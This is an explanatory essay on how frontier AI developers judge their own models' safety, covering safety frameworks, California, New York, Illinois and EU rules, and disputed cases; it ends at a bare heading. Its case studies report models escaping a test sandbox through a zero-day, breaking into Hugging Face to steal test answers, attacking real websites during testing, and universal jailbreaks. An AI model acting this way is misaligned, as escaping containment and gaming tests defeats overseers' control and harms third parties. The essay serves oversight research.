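# When developers certify the safety of their own AI systems

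## What does it mean for an AI developer to certify its own system?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance. They mostly decide for themselves whether their systems are safe enough to use and release. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, so nobody can list in advance everything people will do with it. The cutoff for "frontier" is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of these companies, sets it at a year behind the state of the art. American state laws set it by computing power and cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

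The harms at issue are mostly rare and very large. California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Brundage and colleagues would have inspectors also examine stolen models and social harms such as addiction to AI.

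A safety determination is a decision about whether a given AI system is safe enough to use or release under stated conditions. A model may be acceptable when only the developer's own staff use it under close monitoring, but unacceptable as a free download. Models that are never released can also require a determination, because they can still be stolen or escape their developer's oversight while working inside the company.

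Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from documents that the developers write. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangers it tests for, which results count as too risky, and what it will then do. A threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger protections. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed five frameworks then in force, among them Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The major American developers had promised to keep and follow such frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to the companies' safety policies.

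When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which is mainly a record of the tests and their results but also states what the developer concluded about the model's safety. Some developers also write a risk report, a longer argument that the risk from their models is acceptable. Because a risk report has to connect the test results to a conclusion, it exposes more of the reasoning to criticism than a system card does.

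### How a developer reaches a determination

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published a template framework that any company can fill in. The company first identifies and analyses risks, then decides whether they are acceptable, and then addresses protections and how well they work. For example, it might consider the risk that a person with some training in biology uses its model to make a dangerous pathogen.

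The developer first names the danger and describes who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and which part of the attacker's work the model would make easier. The developer does not test for dangers it leaves out at this step, or set thresholds for them.

Next, testers use stand-ins for the real experiment, because nobody can run it. These include written questions about laboratory problems, harmless procedures that take similar skills, and trials in which some novices have the model's help and others have only the internet. None of these measures the danger directly. For example, a model might do well on the written questions but be little help to someone whose cell culture keeps dying.

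Then the developer has to decide whether the testers pushed the model hard enough. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers who give the model no tools, or word the task clumsily, will get less from it than a determined attacker would. If they test a version that has learned to refuse harmful requests, they may find out little about what it knows because it refuses to answer.

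Even the number of attempts a test allows changes its result. If a model succeeds at a task on one try in ten, a test that allows a single try will show a success rate of 10 per cent. A test that allows ten independent tries and counts any success will show about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). Which figure is relevant depends on whether a real attacker could try ten times and recognise the attempt that worked. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and outsiders can seldom correct for it because, as Brundage and colleagues note, public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test.

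The developer then compares the results with the threshold, which is simple if the threshold is a number. For example, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. OpenAI's framework uses named levels, and requires extra safeguards for a model that the company classes as "High" in cybersecurity. To classify a model this way, somebody has to judge from a set of scores what the model would let people do in the world, and two careful people could disagree about that.

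If the model falls below the threshold, the developer argues that it is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, and that argument depends entirely on the tests and the elicitation. If the model falls above the threshold, the argument depends on the protections: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for misuse, and guarding the model against theft. The developer then has to judge how well these would hold up against people trying to get around them, usually by paying or asking someone to try.

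Some risk always remains, and the developer weighs it. The European Union's Code of Practice has developers estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, then decide whether it is acceptable. There is no agreed way to weigh risks against benefits. A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe may seem negligible compared with a model's medical uses, or it may seem intolerable, and the estimate itself may be little better than a guess. If the risk looks too high, the developer can add protections and assess it again.

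Finally, an executive, a committee or a board signs off on the model as it stands that day. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so after each update someone must also decide whether the earlier sign-off still covers the new model.

### Five roles

One company can write the standard and set its thresholds, produce the evidence, and judge whether the evidence meets the standard. If an outside checker is brought in, the same company can also choose and pay that checker.

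Self-certification means that the maker of a product declares that it meets a safety standard. The maker judges whether the product meets the standard and normally produces the evidence as well. The maker may also write the standard, which gives it more discretion than certifying against a regulator's rules. Frontier AI developers have mostly written their own standards and certified themselves against them, a practice Gallagher criticizes.

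Under an auditee-pays arrangement, an outside body does the checking, but the organisation being checked chooses and pays it, so the checker's income still depends on that organisation. Corporate auditing in the United States works this way. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules. The company prepares its accounts by those rules, and an outside auditor paid by the company gives an opinion on the accounts.

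External verification means that an outside body with access to non-public evidence checks a developer's safety claims. The definition doesn't depend on who pays, so the developer may pay the verifier. Brundage and colleagues want developers to open their systems and records to auditors. They treat payment as an unsolved problem and urge work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

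Not every outsider involved is a verifier in this sense. A developer may hire a laboratory to run one test on one model, then decide for itself what the scores mean. In that case the developer is still judging its own system, using evidence the laboratory helped produce. This distinction is easy to miss when a system card lists several outside organisations as having tested a model, and it matters a good deal in reading the law.

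### What the law requires in late 2026

Three American states and the European Union now have rules that bear on these determinations. All of them build on the frameworks that developers were already publishing. California's legislators wrote in their law that these frameworks were an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

California acted first, with Senate Bill 53. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500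 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including their thresholds, their protections, their use of third parties, and how they review their assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and a system card can serve as this summary. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use, by default every three months.

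These duties require a developer to have a position on each topic and publish it. The statute sets no threshold of its own, and no official approves a model before release. The developer has to describe its approach to outside evaluation and then report how far third-party evaluators were involved, so a company that used none could comply by saying so. California's attorney general can sue afterwards for a civil penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The threat of a penalty gives the company's own words legal force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic complied with the law using a separate document, much thinner than its voluntary policy.

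New York's law is similar to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. The larger difference is that New York creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office may write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could eventually require much more than California does. The law does not require developers to undergo an audit, however. An earlier version of the bill required third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York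 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a frontier AI safety law on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower protections and the duty to file a disclosure statement with the state take effect on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements take effect on January 1, 2028. No developer has yet undergone an audit required by this law.

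The term "safety audit" also overstates what the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires. Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the law's framework and transparency duties. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, on any material deviations, and on its internal controls. An auditor could therefore find that a company skipped a test its framework called for, but the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the threshold was sensible or whether the model is safe.

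To protect the auditor's independence, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. But under the statute, the developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which makes this an auditee-pays arrangement.

Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since frontier developers operate in all three states. At the federal level, there is also the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary.

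The European Union goes further on outside evaluation, though less directly. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the groups that drafted the Code's safety and security chapter. Companies may show compliance in other ways, as ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code.

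According to the text reproduced on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, signatories commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk, determining whether their model meets them, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. Each company sets its own criteria, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it must define its acceptable level of risk in advance, which at least makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results.

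The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model. This requirement stayed in the Code despite talk of dropping it during the drafting, according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory may claim an exemption if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. If neither exemption applies, external evaluators help to produce the evidence, but the company still judges whether the risk is acceptable.

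Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from companies, obtain access to their models and order recalls. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that date. The postponements that the EU agreed in the same year concern a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI. The Commission can use these powers to challenge a company's determination, but the company does not need the Commission's approval before release.

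| Rules | Who writes the standard | Who produces the evidence | Who judges safety | Who chooses and pays any outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developer, on ten set topics | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it uses one |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer, on the same topics | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it uses one |
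| Illinois act, framework and audit from January 2028 | Developer, on the same topics | Developer | Developer; an auditor judges compliance | Developer chooses and pays the auditor |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Developer sets the acceptable risk, within the Code's process | Developer and external evaluators, with exemptions | Developer | Developer appoints the evaluator |

### The case for letting developers judge

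That table shows how much lawmakers deliberately left to the companies. Their reasons are better than critics of self-assessment sometimes acknowledge.

The simplest reason to let developers certify their own systems is that they know them well. A developer knows what went into a model's training, how earlier versions failed, which tests gave odd results, and which protections are new and fragile. Its staff can test a half-finished model, change something, and test it again the next morning. Gallagher thinks the present arrangement is failing, but grants that it was reasonable to start with self-certification because the companies understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep pace.

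The speed of change in AI is a separate argument for letting developers certify their own systems. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers the open-endedness of SB 53 arguably a strength. Ball thinks technologists should lead because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. A statute that named a particular test in 2025 might by now require an uninformative one that every new model passes or every new model fails. California's legislators evidently worried about this, since they told a state agency to review every year whether even the definition of a frontier model needs updating. Outside audits have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. A developer's own determination becomes outdated just as fast, but the developer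 is the first to know that something has changed.

Confidentiality is a strong reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason to keep a few trusted outsiders from seeing the evidence. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone do the same, and a full description of the protections would help people get around them. Trade secrets are a more self-interested reason for withholding information, but a legitimate one, and all three state laws allow developers to redact on both grounds. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the details should stay private, but argue that some trusted outsider must therefore see the evidence on the public's behalf. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and to the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. The Illinois law also lets a developer protect such material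 during an audit by requiring the auditor to read documents on the premises and forbidding copying or note-taking.

A more practical difficulty is a possible shortage of qualified outside evaluators. The EU Code allows for this by exempting companies that cannot find one, and Brundage and colleagues list the growth of the auditing profession among their most urgent problems. They also think their two highest levels of assurance, where auditors take the least on trust from the company, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Until that changes, requiring outsiders to make the final judgement could leave it to people who understand the model less well than its developers do.

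The argument from knowledge is the strongest of these, but its strength varies across the five roles. It is a very good reason for the developer to produce most of the evidence, and some reason for the developer to help write the standard, since outsiders may not know what is worth measuring. It is a weaker reason for the developer to do the judging, because the people who know a model best have often spent a year building it and want to see it released.

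## How well have AI developers' own safety judgements held up?

Outsiders can often tell from published documents whether a developer followed its own safety framework. With more access, they can tell whether its evidence supports its conclusion. They can hardly ever tell whether a model was more dangerous than its developer believed, because that would usually take a disaster or a reported near miss. Most known disputes are therefore about whether developers followed the rules, although an incident in the summer of 2026 came closer to testing a developer's judgement against what actually happened.

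### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Under the company's framework, a High model removes a bottleneck that has kept cyberattacks from growing in scale, for example by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence the model could do this. But the model had passed the preset thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. Each earlier model had fallen short on at least one. OpenAI could no longer rule out this capability, so it assumed the model had it.

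Some of the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for a High model are meant to stop criminals from misusing it, and OpenAI described many of these. Others are meant to address misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding what it can do or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards and alleged that this also breached California's SB 53, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

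OpenAI had already given its answer in a note near the end of the system card. It had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could seem to require misalignment safeguards for any High model used inside the company. It had meant to require them only for High models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on stand-ins. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use worked after the fact, and so could not prevent harm well enough to count as an adequate safeguard.

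Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, came to the same view. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

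OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed a dangerous level of hacking skill was present when it could not rule this out, but assumed autonomy was absent when it could not properly measure it. Because of the second assumption, OpenAI did not have to show that it had safeguards it was still building.

The system card also records a judgement that OpenAI made without a set rule. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's protections that work on many different harmful requests. They found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built another in about ten hours, and it succeeded on 78 per cent of test requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided that the testers' jailbreaks did not justify delaying the release, arguing that such methods are hard to find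 and that its account monitoring would still catch people who used them. That may well be right, but OpenAI did not say how many jailbreaks would have justified a delay.

### The Hugging Face breach

Problems soon emerged with OpenAI's next cybersecurity rating. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model in July 2026, as High but below Critical, the framework's top level. OpenAI explained in the model's system card that Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but had failed in testing to carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets.

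That same month, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had broken out of a locked-down test environment. The models used a zero-day, a previously unknown security flaw, to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026) describes the episode and the argument that followed in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …*.

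A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin thought the unreleased model was "awfully like" one that met the definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading would include both models, but he also gave the best counterargument. The phrase "all severity levels" might require flaws of the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system, and the flaws in this attack may not have been that severe.

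OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It promised a review with outside advisers and a technical report. On August 7, OpenAI repeated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed Sol as High, but it gave no rating for the other model in the breach.

The breach counts against the tests, because OpenAI had cited Sol's failure to complete such attacks as a reason for rating it below Critical, and Sol then took part in a successful one. It doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since a stronger model also took part and nobody outside OpenAI knows which model did the difficult steps. The models also reportedly ran on their own for days, so OpenAI would find it hard to repeat its February argument that its models lack long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

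OpenAI's own technical report in August showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, including an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August risk report, that models under test had unintended internet access in 141,006 instances, three of which led to attacks on real websites. Anthropic noticed none of this until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's argument for low risk relies partly on its ability to notice when models misbehave.

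### Does the rule cover this model?

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher asked whether Google had published new safety tests. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests applied. When asked again, Google said it had also done further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

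That inference depends on the timing, and Google may have had another explanation. But Google's framework calls for new tests after any material increase in performance, whatever the cause. A score that more than doubles looks material even if the underlying model is the same. Google may have met its commitment with the extra tests it mentioned, but it gave outsiders no way to check.

xAI's limit on lying, 50 per cent on the MASK test, left less room for argument because it was a number. One week after publishing it, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on a computer than with one that only chats. xAI had at least stated its limit in advance and published a score that exceeded it, which is more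 than most rules allow outsiders to see. But it also decided, with the result in hand, which models the limit covered.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be the rate of lying, since it is described as just below the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50 by about 1.6 points in either direction. A repeat of the test could easily have put the model over the limit, so the result is weak evidence that the model was any safer than one that scored 51.

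Both accounts come from the Midas Project, which looks for violations and campaigns for stricter rules. It does report the companies' replies, and the two sides disagree mainly about what the rules meant.

### When the company changes the rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to putting a given safeguard in place, or pausing, if a model reached a given capability. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has described the pressure it put on the people making safety judgements.

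According to Gallagher, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with SB 53, defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. The more detailed commitments stayed in Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company can change and the state does not enforce.

A panel of experts convened for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One panellist thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

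Such changes can reasonably be defended, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a rule drafted in 2023 can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he thinks the bar should be much higher when a particular model is waiting for release. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects its developer to reword the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic narrowed its definition for novel biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. OpenAI announced the same month that it was rewriting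 its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and described the changes as part of a general tightening of standards.

If a developer drops a promise when it rewrites its safety commitments, it can no longer break that promise, so its count of violations can fall even if its models are as dangerous as before.

### METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning

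A company can follow its rules and still reason badly. The most detailed outside look at a developer's reasoning is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026. Anthropic had concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, taking over scientific research and development and so causing a catastrophe, for instance by speeding up AI progress beyond anyone's control.

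Anthropic argued, roughly, that many kinds of automated research could be dangerous, but that AI research, the field it understands best, could serve as an early indicator for the others. Because Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company concluded that the model was not close to automating AI research, and that the risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low.

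Anthropic could no longer get much evidence for the middle step from its automated tests, because its models had reached the top of most of them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

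METR's most damaging objection to the survey was that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at one in a thousand, so the survey can't support a claim that the risk is very low.

The survey's wording also favoured reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that it would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, and in the key table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and METR thought staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also doubted that staff could judge such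 things accurately, because its own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their work.

Two objections would have stood even if the survey had been perfect. First, Anthropic did not explicitly argue that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology. Second, a model could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while humans only chose the direction.

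METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of outside evidence. Its own tests of the model supported that conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on its internal use, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

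This is a mixed result for self-assessment. Anthropic was right, as far as anyone can tell, but some of the evidence that persuaded METR wasn't available until months after Anthropic had decided to release.

METR published two versions of the review. The original assesses Anthropic's report as METR received it, and lists two further faults. The more serious is a miscount, because one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the crucial question. The accurate result was that fifteen thought the chance was below 50 per cent and one had not answered. The lesser fault is that Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. The updated version omits both faults because METR expected Anthropic to correct them. Both versions contain the same criticisms of the argument and the same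 verdict, and METR recommends reading the original.

However, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same model, judged that Anthropic had represented the evidence clearly for the most part.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the price of a test

Anthropic made a similar judgement about a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It concluded that the model did not meet the threshold of being able to give a well-funded team the very specialised expertise needed to design and use a novel chemical or biological weapon. Outside reviewers working from the public evidence thought this was probably right but found the support thin.

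Anthropic had relied mostly on experts who worked with the model and then judged its ideas and advice. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed the help it could give with chemical weapons. The reviewers were also troubled that Anthropic had reported no outside assessment of these risks, though it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers.

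The reviewers' most specific criticism concerned elicitation, meaning how fully a test draws out a model's abilities. In one automated test, participants had to work out how a hidden system scored RNA sequences, then design sequences that would score well. Humans spent up to two or three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A million tokens cost about $50 at the list price of a sister model, while a scientist with the right skills earns the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

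A real weapons programme would have no reason to stop at $50, the test's spending limit. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, and this one scored below the maximum, so the test may have understated its ability. Measuring by how much would require running it again. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic rerun the test with a larger budget, publish how the score changes as the budget grows, or justify the limit.

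### Decisions that cost the developer something

Developers have also made decisions that went against their commercial interest. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls ASL-3, which it had designed for models that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, though it had not established that it was, so it accepted tighter security and filters that sometimes block legitimate users.

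OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex followed the same logic, and the company has treated several models as High in biology. To be cautious, it counts refusals on its biology tests as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that they aren't mistaken for a lack of capability.

The most disruptive example is OpenAI's Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that this unreleased model was Critical in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements. Axios reported that by August 18 OpenAI had also paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger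 protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI had planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first.

OpenAI deserves credit for this, with some qualifications. It acted weeks after a humiliating breach, when many people were watching. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt "further development", but it halted only the parts that fell short of its new requirements. It then judged for itself that the new protections were good enough, and the model was on sale 27 days after the first announcement.

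Anthropic has also restricted access to its Mythos system, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and it keeps a model more capable than Mythos 5 for internal use only. It may be withholding that model out of caution, but Mowshowitz notes that the model may just be specialised for Anthropic's own work. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with safeguards. The US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. So a government can disagree about whether a model is safe to release, even with a developer that has been careful by the industry's standards.

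Precautions can also fail without the developer noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed at the time, in the classifiers it uses as a precaution to screen for dangerous requests. It retroactively judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had thought, and it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists. Anthropic chose to tell the public about the gap, which Mowshowitz thinks it did not have to do. Overall, he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release and when, though they have made mistakes elsewhere.

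### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The broadest comparison between developers is the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and used a survey to fill gaps. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas.

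| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
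| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The panel's comments on risk assessment are more informative than the letter grades. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it acknowledged that its staff had used the model broadly for a period before the testing finished.

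Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to download. It argued, in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, which partly explains their low grades. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panellists share its worries.

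A more basic limitation is that the grades measure practices. The institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and gave OpenAI one of the three best grades for risk assessment. OpenAI may well have earned that grade for the breadth of its testing, but that testing did not prepare it for what its models did in July.

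### Why these cases give no error rate

Dividing the number of disputed cases by the number of models would not show how often developers get these decisions wrong, because people disagree about what counts as an error. If OpenAI read its framework correctly, the GPT-5.3-Codex case was not a violation. Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 was weak, but its conclusion was apparently true, so that case could be counted as an error or not.

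The total number of safety decisions is also unknown, since companies make many about internal use and publish few of them. The decisions that outsiders dispute are unrepresentative. Anthropic publishes long risk reports, which give critics more to criticize, while Mistral has no safety framework to violate.

The absence of catastrophes is only limited evidence that developers' safety judgements were right. A developer that released 50 models, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, would still have about a 60 per cent chance of causing none (0.99^50), although that risk per model is far higher than almost anyone would accept. Excessive caution is even harder to detect. If Claude Opus 4 never needed its extra protections, nothing that happened after its release would have shown this.

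The cases above can't be used to estimate an error rate because they aren't a random sample. They came to light because a watchdog complained, a company disclosed something, or a model got out. To estimate the rate, a second team would have to repeat the tests behind a random selection of safety determinations, with the same access as the original team and a generous budget.

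## Why might a capable and honest developer still err in its own favour?

Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, gets ambiguous results, and releases the model anyway. The developer's managers may think the model is dangerous but say it is safe. They may sincerely think it is safe because they hoped to find that it was. Or they may correctly see a real risk in the results and accept it because a rival is about to release something similar.

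Outsiders would see much the same system card in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The threat of a fine may stop a liar, but it does little to deter someone who believes what she is saying. An unbiased tester would correct wishful thinking about the results, but wouldn't help much if the company had set a generous limit.

### Deliberate misstatement

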